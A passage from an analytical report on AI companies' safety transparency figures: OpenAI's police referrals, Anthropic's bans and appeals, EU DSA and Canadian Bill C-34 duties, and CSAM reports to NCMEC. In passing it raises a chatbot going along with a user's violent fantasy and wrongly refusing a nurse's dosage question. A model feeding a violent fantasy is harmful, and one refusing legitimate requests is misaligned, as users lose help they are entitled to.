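OpenAI left out nearly everything a reader would need to interpret the figure. Rijo points out that it didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how many led to arrests or charges. It also gave no number of users or conversations and no figure for any earlier quarter. The lack of earlier figures is probably the most serious omission, because they would show how referrals changed when OpenAI loosened its criteria. A rise from 20 referrals a quarter to 200 would suggest that the old threshold had excluded many cases like Van Rootselaar's, while a rise from 180 to 200 would make the change in criteria look much less important. Bot Mutiny's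 *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that the post offers no way to check the number independently.

It isn't clear what kinds of danger the figure covers. Rijo says the referrals were about possible violence, but one of the two news stories OpenAI linked as examples is about cyberstalking in Florida.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. The reports will explain how the company detects, investigates and responds to violence and similar problems, and will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", which OpenAI hasn't specified. If it publishes a total for the half-year, readers can subtract the 200 or so from the third quarter to get the fourth-quarter figure and compare two quarters for the first time.

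That comparison may be hard to interpret, since OpenAI announced new safeguards in the same post. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause a user's account if this happens repeatedly. Ending conversations early could reduce referrals because reviewers would have less to read, or increase them if staff treat a series of ended chats as a warning sign. The safeguards were due to start rolling out in November, halfway through the fourth quarter.

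### An arrest in Brazil

OpenAI wrote that its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". One of the two stories it linked as evidence is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo.

For almost two months the man exchanged messages with ChatGPT that, according to the police, showed that he planned to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. In one message he wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and the boy, and that the person had refused because a child was involved. In another he wrote that he wanted to understand where his desire to kill people came from. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report, says that the justice ministry's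 cybercrime unit passed the information to the state police, who arrested the man three days later, on 19 June. They believed he meant to kill his son by the 20th.

The police found four bottles of unidentified substances and a noose in his house. The head of the state's cybercrime police said everything the platform had reported proved true at the scene. The man denies that he intended to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. He was released without charge on 13 August after 54 days in custody, but he must wear an electronic tag and may not contact his son or the boy's mother. The investigation continues.

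The lawyer also makes the serious objection that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. "I want to kill" reads differently as an unprompted announcement than as an answer to a chatbot's question about the user's darkest thoughts. If ChatGPT played along with a fantasy, its replies might have prompted much of the detail that made it look like a plan. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) reports that experts also stress the need to examine the whole conversation. But the replies can't account for the bottles or the rope, and with a date four days away, the police could hardly have waited for a complete transcript before acting.

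This case is hard to count in a transparency report. The man was arrested but not charged. The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have cost him 54 days of freedom over things he would never have done. The location is also ambiguous, because OpenAI notified an American agency about a user in Brazil. The case cannot be among the 200 referrals of the third quarter, because the Brazilian police had the information by the middle of June.

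### Why most automated flags are false

Companies don't pass every worrying conversation to the police, mainly because false alarms would far outnumber real threats. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning an attack this year. A detector that catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 990 planners and about a million other people.

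| | Planning an attack | Not planning an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | 999,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,999,001 |

The detector raises about a million flags, of which 990 are correct, so a flagged user has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of being a real planner. Because planners are so rare, even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more false flags than correct ones. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in a million.

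Human review makes the problem manageable. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing a million flags would take about 83 people a year, which a large company could easily afford. Suppose the reviewers recognise 90% of the real planners and mistakenly report one in 1,000 of the others. The police would then receive 891 correct reports and about 1,000 mistaken ones, and the reviewers would miss 99 planners whom the software had flagged.

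The result in the example depends heavily on the reviewers' error rates, which OpenAI doesn't publish. OpenAI's 200 referrals came out of a process with several such stages, so the example doesn't show that most of them were mistaken. Real cases are also less clear-cut than the table, because someone may be fantasising in June and planning in January.

### Where to set the threshold

The best argument for companies referring people to the police on weaker evidence is that the police can find out things a company can't. A company's reviewer sees only text, while an officer can talk to the person and check whether they own a gun, have a criminal record or have frightened the neighbours. Companies that wait for proof of a plan are attempting an investigation they can't complete. A missed referral may also do far more harm than a mistaken one, since it may lead to several deaths rather than an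 unpleasant visit.

But a mistaken referral can do much more harm than a visit, as it did in Brazil if the farmer is innocent. A looser rule would also produce many more mistaken referrals. Suppose the invented company tells its reviewers to pass on anything doubtful, and they then report 99% of the planners but also 1% of the others. The police get 980 correct reports instead of 891, and about 10,000 mistaken ones instead of 1,000. That is roughly 100 more reports about innocent people for each additional planner reported. An overstretched police force might start to skim the reports, and could then miss planners it would have caught under the stricter rule.

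Some of the harm would fall on people who never come to anyone's attention. People use chatbots to write crime fiction, to vent after an argument, and to talk about violent thoughts that frighten them. Those in the last group may keep quiet if they expect to be reported to the police, and then ChatGPT can't calm them down or point them to help. This is plausible, but no one knows how many people would react that way, and it would be hard to measure.

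Whether finding one more planner justifies 100 mistaken reports depends mostly on what the police do with the reports. Many people would accept the mistakes if an officer knocks on the door, talks to the person and leaves. The mistakes seem far worse if officers arrive with guns drawn, or if a report leads to weeks in jail. A company with users in nearly every country can't assume the gentler response, so there is a good case for a reporting threshold that varies with the police force receiving the report. O'Leary takes a small step in this direction in the letter by promising to take "the Canadian context" into account.

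In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group, warns against a "reporting-first approach". It thinks this approach would raise privacy and constitutional concerns while neglecting how companies design their chatbots. Better design would probably reduce the number of dangerous conversations, but companies would still have to decide what to do when a user describes a dangerous plan.

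A few figures would make this dispute less speculative. The company could publish the number of cases at each stage, from flag to referral, to show how many the reviewers filter out. If the police told the company what they found, it could also report the share of referrals in which they found a real threat, found no threat, or could not tell. The company could also count the attackers whose accounts its staff had reviewed but not referred. Van Rootselaar is one, and the public cannot tell whether there are others. The company would need to give the date of any change in the criteria beside each figure.

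### Canada's Bill C-34

On 10 June 2026, the Canadian government introduced a bill that would make some of this compulsory. Operators of large chatbots would have to submit a "digital safety plan" to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and publish a version of it. The government describes these plans as transparency reports.

Section 58 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) requires an operator to describe the criteria and processes, "if any", by which it decides whether to notify the police that a user's content suggests a risk of death or serious injury to someone else. The operator must also give the number of notifications, the name of each agency it notified and the circumstances of each case. The public version must omit the circumstances, along with anything else about a notification that could prejudice a criminal investigation. Accredited researchers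 could get access to some of the companies' other data but not to the circumstances, so only the Commission could judge whether the referrals were sensible.

The words "if any" mean that section 58 doesn't oblige a company to have criteria or to refer anyone. Lawyers read it the same way in Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*, which says that companies must disclose their policies and statistics, and the public can then form a view on what companies ought to report. Future regulations could still create a duty to report. Section 52 requires operators to take whatever measures those regulations prescribe for users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and its wording doesn't obviously rule out a call to the police.

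An opinion piece in the Epoch Times argues that the vague obligations and large penalties in the bill's AI provisions give companies every incentive to be overly cautious at their users' expense. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the maximum fine at 5% of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. The argument is weaker for referrals than for other parts of the bill, because companies have no duty to report users to the police and so can't be fined for failing to. Publishing the number of referrals could still put some pressure on companies, since one with few referrals would look careless after the next attack.

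The Tumbler Ridge case shows a gap in the bill. Had the bill been in force in 2025, OpenAI would have had to disclose its threshold for notifying the police, and people could have criticized the requirement of imminent planning before anyone died. But the figures would not have included the decision about Van Rootselaar's account, because section 58 requires a count only of the cases in which a company notified the police, not of those in which its staff considered doing so and decided against it.

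The bill isn't law yet. The House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). By 5 December it had one day of public testimony left and was due to move on to amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Most of the argument has been about the definition of hate speech and a ban on social media accounts for under-16s.

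After the committee, the bill must still pass the House and the Senate. The cabinet must then set up the Commission, and regulations must set the number of users at which the law applies to a chatbot and the period each plan covers. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report will almost certainly come out before any of these plans.

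## Account bans, appeals and other moderation

Chatbot companies deal with most users who break their rules by warning them, restricting what they can do or banning them, rather than referring them to the police. Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day.

An enforcement action is anything a company does to a user or to content for breaking its rules, such as banning an account. An appeal is a user's request that the company reconsider, and an overturn is an enforcement action that the company reverses after an appeal. If a company notices its own mistake and restores an account before the user appeals, that isn't an overturn. Each banned account counts as one ban, so a person who loses five accounts adds five to the total.

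### What a ban count leaves out

A ban often comes after several milder steps. In its first DSA report, which covers most of 2024, OpenAI describes an automated system that records each account's violations and sends the user warnings. If the misuse continues, OpenAI may cut off access to one service or close the account. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company can also stop a user from sharing a conversation, block a search result, delete a forum post, or restrict access to a GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user has customised. It doesn't say how many times it has done any of these things.

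According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company also warns users and can put a whole organisation on hold for "unusual activity", even if some members' own accounts are in good standing. It doesn't explain whether such a hold counts as one ban, one ban per member, or no ban.

Other measures leave the account open. A company can end a chat with a user who fixates on violence, switch a sensitive conversation to a stricter model, or apply its limits for teenagers to anyone its software judges to be under 18. Ban figures don't include these measures, even though an adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager loses part of the service. A company could reasonably argue that the measures aren't enforcement, since the users affected may have broken no rule.

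The biggest omission from these reports is refusals. A refusal is much less serious for the user than a ban, since they can rephrase the request or try another chatbot. But a model might wrongly refuse to tell a nurse which dose of a drug is dangerous, or give that information to a poisoner who pretends to be a nurse.

Refusals also affect the number of bans. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for phishing emails. If the model writes them, the company has clear evidence to ban all 1,000. If the model refuses and 700 people give up, the company may ban only the 300 who persist. Bans would fall by 70% because the model improved, even though just as many people asked for phishing emails.

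A total number of refusals wouldn't help much, because a model that refused everything would have the highest total. Error rates from a random sample would be more useful. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 requests and judge 9,900 harmless and 100 harmful. If the model refused 99 of the harmless requests and answered 10 of the harmful ones, it wrongly refused 1% of harmless requests and wrongly answered 10% of harmful ones. A company that published both rates could show whether it had reduced one kind of mistake by making more of the other.

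### Anthropic's bans and appeals since 2024

Anthropic has published figures for four half-years, starting with *Platform Security* (2025). The last two columns show appeals divided by bans and overturns divided by appeals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
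| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

In early 2025, bans fell by more than a third, but appeals barely changed. Perhaps the drop was mostly in bans that nobody appeals, such as those on fake accounts.

The changes were much larger in early 2026, when bans and appeals both grew about eightfold and reversals grew 25-fold. If appeals had succeeded at the same rate as in the previous half-year, Anthropic would have reversed about 13,000 bans instead of 42,000.

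The success rates are rough because Anthropic may not decide an appeal filed in June until July. Its help page warns of slow replies after a recent launch and a rise in email. If Anthropic had decided only half of the 398,000 appeals by the end of June 2026, about 21% of those decided would have succeeded.

### The eightfold jump in bans

Anthropic doesn't explain the jump on its page. A possible cause is a change in what counts as a ban. On the archived pages from February and August 2025, Anthropic wrote that it might act against a user who "has violated our Usage Policy". The 2026 text also covers breaches of its consumer and commercial terms of service and of its Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use Claude. Under that wording, the total could include people who only used Claude from an unsupported country as well as people who used it to write ransomware.

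The timing doesn't fit, however, because the wider wording was already on the page that Anthropic updated on 29 January 2026, which gave a figure of 1.45 million for late 2025. The change in wording may explain part of the rise from 690,000 to 1.45 million, but the jump to 11.4 million came later, under identical wording. Anthropic might still have begun to enforce its regional limits seriously only in 2026, or it might have counted regional bans from the start and merely corrected the description.

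Growth in users surely explains some of the increase, but it could explain all of it only if Claude had about eight times as many users as in the previous half-year. Growth also can't easily explain why a larger share of appeals succeeded. If Anthropic had banned the same sorts of people for the same reasons and with the same accuracy, the success rate should have stayed at about 3%. A rise in abuse explains the higher rate even less well, because a larger share of the banned users would have deserved their bans.

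Automated sign-ups could produce millions of bans, because one person with a script can open thousands of accounts and a company that spots the pattern can close them all in an afternoon. But the share of bans appealed hardly changed, and a surge in fake accounts should have lowered it, since people who run such scripts presumably don't appeal often. Fake accounts could still explain much of the jump in bans if the real people whom Anthropic banned appealed more often than before, or if the scripts filed appeals too.

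More aggressive detection could explain why both the number of bans and the share of successful appeals rose, if it caught more violators but also more innocent users. Stricter enforcement of regional limits could also explain both, since travellers and people using VPNs (which hide a user's location) may seem to be in an unsupported country and be able to clear up the mistake on appeal. These two explanations look the most likely, though Anthropic could also have become more lenient on appeals.

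Anthropic could largely settle why bans increased by publishing the number for each reason. Its help page lists three reasons: repeated violations of the Usage Policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and violations of the terms of service. These counts would show how much of the increase came from regional limits. The number of accounts banned within an hour of sign-up would give a fair idea of how much scripts contributed, and the number of active accounts would show the effect of growth.

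It is harder to tell whether bans rose because detection improved or because abuse became more common. Anthropic could run its 2025 detectors on a sample of conversations from 2026. If the old detectors flagged about the same share as in 2025, the new detectors would probably be responsible for the extra bans. If they flagged a much larger share, abuse had probably become more common.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

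Anthropic overturned the ban in 10.6% of appeals in early 2026. The share of all its bans that were mistakes may differ, because the users who appealed are not a random sample of those banned. Someone banned for no good reason is more likely to appeal than a scammer who can quickly open another account.

The figures are compatible with very different numbers of mistaken bans. If every wrongly banned user appealed and Anthropic judged each appeal correctly, it made 42,000 mistakes, or 0.37% of all bans. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, it made about 1.2 million. The true number is probably between the two, but it could be higher if Anthropic rejected appeals it should have granted.

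A company might overturn a ban to give a user a second chance after a real violation, so an overturn doesn't necessarily mean that the ban was a mistake. The overturn rate also leaves out violators whom the company failed to ban, because they have nothing to appeal.

A rising overturn rate can be good news if a company has started to take appeals seriously. An appeal may be the first time anyone looks closely at a case. Software probably made most of Anthropic's original ban decisions, since checking 11.4 million bans in six months, at ten minutes each, would have required about 1,900 full-time reviewers. Checking 398,000 appeals at the same rate would have required only about 66.

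To estimate its real error rate, a company could take a few thousand bans at random, including ones that nobody appealed, and give them to reviewers who don't know the original decision.

Social media companies overturn a larger share of the decisions that users contest. Platforms reversed 30% of 165 million contested decisions over two years, according to European Commission figures reported in Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. The comparison is weak evidence of whose decisions are more accurate, because the platforms' total includes content removals as well as suspensions.

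### What the DSA requires

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not publish a worldwide ban count. Its only figures on account closures in general are in its DSA reports, which are limited to the European Union.

Article 15 of the DSA requires online intermediaries to report at least once a year on "any content moderation that they engaged in", as quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The reports must cover orders from national authorities, notices of illegal content, action taken on the intermediary's own initiative, complaints, and the use and accuracy of automated tools. Most small firms are exempt. Article 24 requires online platforms, which make users' content available to the public, to also report disputes that users took to an outside settlement body and suspensions of people who misuse the service or its complaints system.

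Companies used to choose their own format. Since July 2025 they have had to use common templates from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), and the first reports using them were due in early 2026. The templates have separate columns for account suspensions and terminations. They also separate complaints by whether the company upheld its decision, reversed it in full or in part, or never reached a decision. Readers could therefore calculate the success rate among decided complaints, which a backlog wouldn't distort.

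Companies must report the precision and recall of their automated tools. Precision is the share of flagged items that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the tool flagged. If a tool flags 1,000 messages, 900 of them correctly, and misses another 900 violations, its precision is 90% and its recall is 50%. Overturned bans are some hint of poor precision but don't show how many violations the tool missed.

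Companies must also explain any change in how they define or calculate their numbers, which Anthropic's worldwide page does not do. They must give some measure of how much illegal or rule-breaking content people were exposed to, such as its share of all views. This is close to prevalence, though views are an awkward unit for chatbots.

The templates don't make clear how to report a chatbot's refusals to answer. The section on a company's own moderation covers restrictions on "information provided by the recipients of the service", meaning what users supply. A refused answer would have come from the model, so it has no obvious place in the spreadsheet.

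### Which parts of a chatbot are covered

The DSA regulates services that carry, store or help people find other people's information. It predates ChatGPT's success, and a model that writes its own answers doesn't fit neatly into its categories. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) assess ChatGPT's functions separately. ChatGPT meets the DSA's definition of a search engine, which covers searches of "in principle, all websites", when it searches the web. They argue that it acts as a hosting service when it stores users' prompts, and that the public catalogue of GPTs resembles an online platform.

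Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT is a kind of search engine even when it answers from its training alone, because it meets the same need for information and stores knowledge somewhat like an index does. This argument is less convincing. A model that answers from its training may be as useful as a search engine, but it doesn't search any websites, and they concede that its knowledge can't be traced to particular sources. The question affects many conversations, because ChatGPT used search for only 46% of queries, by the estimate they cite.

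OpenAI and Anthropic cover different parts of their services in their reports under the EU Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers the ChatGPT chat interface, search, GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Claude.ai features that Anthropic considers within the law's scope. It explicitly excludes the protections that come from Claude's training, and adds that the templates are "not always suitable" for such a service. Differences between the two companies' European totals would therefore partly reflect how each company interprets the DSA.

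### What the companies' European reports contain

OpenAI's first report covers 17 February to 31 December 2024, and its second covers all of 2025. Each has a written explanation and a separate file of counts. OpenAI received no orders from EU member states under the DSA in either period, but European police could still have requested user data under other laws. OpenAI refers readers to its separate reports on government requests.

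All the moderation OpenAI did on its own initiative in 2024 was for breaches of its own terms. This is normal. Agence Europe reports that, according to the Commission, platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 on their own terms. The figures are of little use for estimating how much illegal material OpenAI found, because a company can remove something illegal and record it simply as a breach of its rules.

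OpenAI's 2024 report is disappointing on the accuracy of its moderation. People usually review the violations that can lead to a ban, and a human decides appeals, but OpenAI gives no error rate for either. It reports that a new version of its automated moderation model for GPTs scored 42% better on an internal test combining precision and recall. That could be a real improvement, but it doesn't show how many harmless GPTs the system removed.

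According to the notes to OpenAI's 2025 report, the spreadsheet column "Provision of the service Suspension" includes warnings, so it counts some people who never lost access. OpenAI also counts two actions when it removes an item and closes the account behind it, so the total number of actions overstates the number of users it punished.

The response times for broad categories can also be misleading, because OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians without weighting them by the number of reports. Suppose one subcategory has 10,000 reports and a median of one hour, while two others have five reports each and medians of 100 and 200 hours. The category's figure would be 100 hours, although OpenAI dealt with at least half of the reports within about an hour.

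Reports that a company ignores may not affect its median response time, because the templates let companies leave out cases in which they decided not to act. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the campaign group CCDH, describes a test from September 2025. Researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, held two conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders, and reported harmful answers to OpenAI. By the group's account, 19 of the 20 reports got no response. If OpenAI had acted on the other one after an hour and closed the rest without action, it could have reported a median of one hour. Twenty reports from one test are too few to show how OpenAI treats reports in general, but the example shows why companies should publish the number of reports received alongside any median.

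Anthropic's European report covers May to December 2025, and its counts are also in a separate spreadsheet. They include bans and other action against accounts, as well as web addresses that Anthropic's search provider blocked at its direction. Because the eight months don't match Anthropic's usual half-year periods, a reader can't subtract the European bans from the worldwide total to get the number elsewhere. The report also doesn't explain the eightfold jump, which came just after the period it covers. The next European report, on the whole of 2026, is due by the end of February 2027. If bans rose sharply in Europe too, its breakdown by category might reveal the cause, though bans for using Claude from an unsupported country would presumably be rare there.

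### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a status for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. It is the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), but didn't also designate it a very large platform, although Lorente and Gardhouse's analysis might have suggested that it would.

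ChatGPT was far above the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT search averaged 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026, up from 120.4 million a year earlier. Anthropic gave no exact number for the six months to October 2025 but said its services were "well below" the threshold, so it still has to report only once a year.

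OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to minors, health, elections and fundamental rights, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. It must also publish moderation figures every six months, with the number of moderators and the accuracy of its automated tools for each official EU language. The first full half-year under these rules is January to June 2027, and the figures for that period are due by the end of August.

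It is still uncertain how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messaging. They think OpenAI may still have to assess the risks of ordinary chats, because the law extends to systems related to the search engine.

OpenAI will also have to publish the number of users in each member state, so readers will be able to calculate the rate of its European bans. That rate may be too high, because the user figures OpenAI publishes under the DSA cover only people who use ChatGPT search, while its report counts bans across all of ChatGPT.

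## Reports of child sexual abuse material

Companies decide for themselves when to ban a user, but US law requires them to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) once they know about it. They report it to the CyberTipline, which NCMEC, a private nonprofit, created in 1998. NCMEC's *Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that federal law defines CSAM as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. A sexual story about a child without images therefore falls outside the definition, though a company may still ban the user who asked for it.

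### The duty to report

Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a company must report apparent CSAM as soon as reasonably possible after gaining "actual knowledge" of it. The section does not require companies to monitor users or scan their files. A chatbot company that never checked uploads could therefore report almost nothing and still obey the law, so a low count does not necessarily mean there was little CSAM on its service.

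The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, extended the reporting duty to cover child sex trafficking and online enticement. A company with at least 100 million monthly users faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly and wilfully fails to report, and up to $1 million after that. Companies must also keep the contents of each report for a year, up from 90 days.

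A report can include the user's email address, network address and location, the time of the upload, and the files themselves. But the law leaves the contents to "the sole discretion of the provider", so a company can legally send a report that is nearly empty.

NCMEC reviews the reports, tries to work out where each offence took place, and makes them available to the police. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, it received 21.3 million reports that year, 77% of them about uploads by users outside the United States. It escalated more than 53,000 as urgent. NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it gives the police enough to act on, and "informational" if it contains too little or concerns viral images that many people have already reported. (These referrals are separate from the ones OpenAI makes directly to the police about violence.)

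### Known files and new ones

Companies find most known CSAM by hash matching. Software turns each image into a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends perceptual hashes, which still match after someone resizes or compresses the file. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Its analysts check an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list.

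The company has to decide how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match. Suppose each fingerprint is a string of 256 ones and zeros. A resized copy might differ from the original in 10 places, and an unrelated picture in about 128. A company that allows up to 30 differences will catch the copy and almost never flag an innocent picture. If it allows 80, it will also catch heavily edited copies, but about one innocent picture in 100 will match something on a list of 12 million by chance, assuming the fingerprints of unrelated pictures differ at random.

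Hash matching can't find new images, whether photographed or generated by a model. For those, companies use classifiers, which estimate from the picture itself whether it shows abuse. A classifier can find images of new victims, but it can also wrongly flag an innocent picture, such as a photo of a toddler's rash that a parent shows to a chatbot.

Anthropic is unusual in publishing how many reports came from each detection method. In the first half of 2026, most of its reports (12,614) came from hash matching, which detects copies of known files rather than new material. A classifier accounted for 2,018, and another 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a minor.

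These three categories add up to 14,825, which is 254 fewer than Anthropic's total of 15,079. Overlap between the categories can't explain the gap, because it would make their sum larger than the total. Anthropic may have left out a small category, such as follow-up reports, or made a mistake.

### Reports, files, accounts and victims

Suppose a man uploads the same ten photographs of one child from each of two accounts. The company reports each account, then sends a third report with more information about him. It has sent three reports about 20 pieces of content from two accounts, but there are only ten different photographs and one victim.

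OpenAI counts in a similar way. It may send several reports about one user or one file, and its total includes supplemental reports on the worst cases. Files can far outnumber accounts. In 2025, Amazon reported 21,437 images from its photo-storage service, affecting 3,069 accounts. Many of the images reported to the CyberTipline are duplicates. Of the 29.4 million images that companies submitted that year, 13.9 million were unique. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

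The table shows all of Anthropic's figures and OpenAI's figures for the first half of each year. A dash marks a missing figure. OpenAI's 2024 figures come from a WIRED article, *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*.

| Company and period | Reports | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
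| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | – | 421 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | – | 613 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | – | 5,005 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 15,079 | – |

The number of reports OpenAI made rose about 80-fold between early 2024 and early 2025, while the amount of content in them rose 23-fold. The average number of pieces of content per report fell from 3.4 to about one, so a good part of the rise in reports came from OpenAI putting less content in each one.

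OpenAI's reports still averaged about one file each in early 2026, although OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) advises companies to bundle reports by user or incident instead of sending one per file. OpenAI could be following this advice if most offenders upload a single file, or if supplementary reports without files offset some large bundles. The totals are also consistent with OpenAI sending one report per file.

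Anthropic switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports in 2026, so its apparent threefold increase that year compares different units. The amount of content would have tripled if each report contained one file, but risen about tenfold if each contained 3.4, as OpenAI's did in early 2024. Anthropic could make its figures comparable across years by publishing both counts, as OpenAI does.

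### Uploads and attempts to generate

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) states that the company reports both uploads of abuse material and requests to generate it. Some users upload abuse images and ask ChatGPT to describe them, and others try to get it to produce sexual content about children. OpenAI doesn't publish separate totals for uploads and requests, so its 126,597 reports don't show how often its models produced abuse images. Many of the reports may concern requests that a model refused.

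OpenAI also does not make clear how it counts written material. In one passage of the post, it promises to report anyone who tries to generate CSAM or child sexual exploitation material, a broader category. In another, about sexual stories and role-play involving minors, it says it bans the accounts and reports them "when apparent CSAM is involved". A user who asked only for a story might therefore be banned without being counted in the CyberTipline figures.

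Anthropic says its detection tools are aimed at material that users upload to its services, and none of its published categories is for attempts to generate abuse images. This is another reason not to use OpenAI's total, which is about eight times Anthropic's, to measure how much more abuse there is on ChatGPT.

### Why the numbers rise

As with bans, a rise in reports may only mean that a company is looking harder, for instance by scanning more of its products, loosening its matching threshold or adding a classifier. Even if the company changes nothing, its count may rise when NCMEC adds hashes to the shared list, because uploads that previously went undetected now match.

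New features also affect the number of reports. A chatbot that handles only text can't receive an abuse photograph, so adding image uploads creates a new source of reports. OpenAI released its video app Sora in September 2025, and any reports from it would first appear in the figures for the second half of that year.

Changes in the law can greatly affect the number of reports. Online platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports about child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after the REPORT Act made such reports compulsory. In *The Work Never Stops* (2026), NCMEC attributes the increase to the Act and considers the new figure more realistic. Presumably, most of this trafficking was already happening before the Act.

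Counts can also fall because of changes in how reports are submitted. Total CyberTipline reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC introduced a way to bundle reports about viral content, according to the advocacy group Fight the New Drug.

Even so, abuse may be growing. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds and removes abuse images, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its count also depends on how and where its analysts search, but not on OpenAI's upload features or Anthropic's classifier.

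### A million false alarms from Amazon

In March 2026, NCMEC announced that it had received more than 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, compared with 67,000 in 2024. Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million of them after scanning public web data that it planned to use to train its models, so these reports did not involve chatbot users.

Nearly all of these reports were wrong. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) said that human reviewers had confirmed only 4,376 of the 1,098,047 suspected files as CSAM, and that it had retracted the rest. Amazon had scanned billions of items and wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 of them, but 99.6% of its flags were mistakes. It had set a loose matching threshold to avoid missing anything. A loose threshold is sensible for cleaning training data, since discarding an innocent picture does little harm, but it is a poor basis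 for automatically reporting a crime.

The public misunderstood the reports for months. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* attributes this partly to the CyberTipline form, which has a single "Generative AI" checkbox. Companies tick it for AI-generated images, but also for known photographs in training data and for text prompts. Of 485,000 reports with the box ticked in early 2025, 380,000 came from Amazon, and none of those involved AI-generated images. The New York Times used the total in an article about AI-generated images "flooding the Internet".

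OpenAI was a distant second, with about 75,000 reports. That is almost exactly its total for the half-year, so NCMEC seems to have counted practically all of OpenAI's reports as AI-related, including any about uploads of old photographs. Everyone else together sent about 30,000. Google's share is unknown because, as the WIRED article notes, it doesn't separate AI-related reports from the rest.

Amazon and NCMEC disagree about who should have clarified this. Amazon told Engadget that it warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would lack the information needed to act on them. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon chose not to give detail, and that it learned of the false positives only in January 2026. Both accounts could be true, since Amazon could have warned NCMEC about the missing details without telling it that nearly every report was wrong.

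### What NCMEC counts now

By August 2026, NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page had changed the figure from 1.5 million to "more than 400,000". The page doesn't explain the change, but the difference matches Amazon's 1.1 million reports. The page divides the remaining reports as follows.

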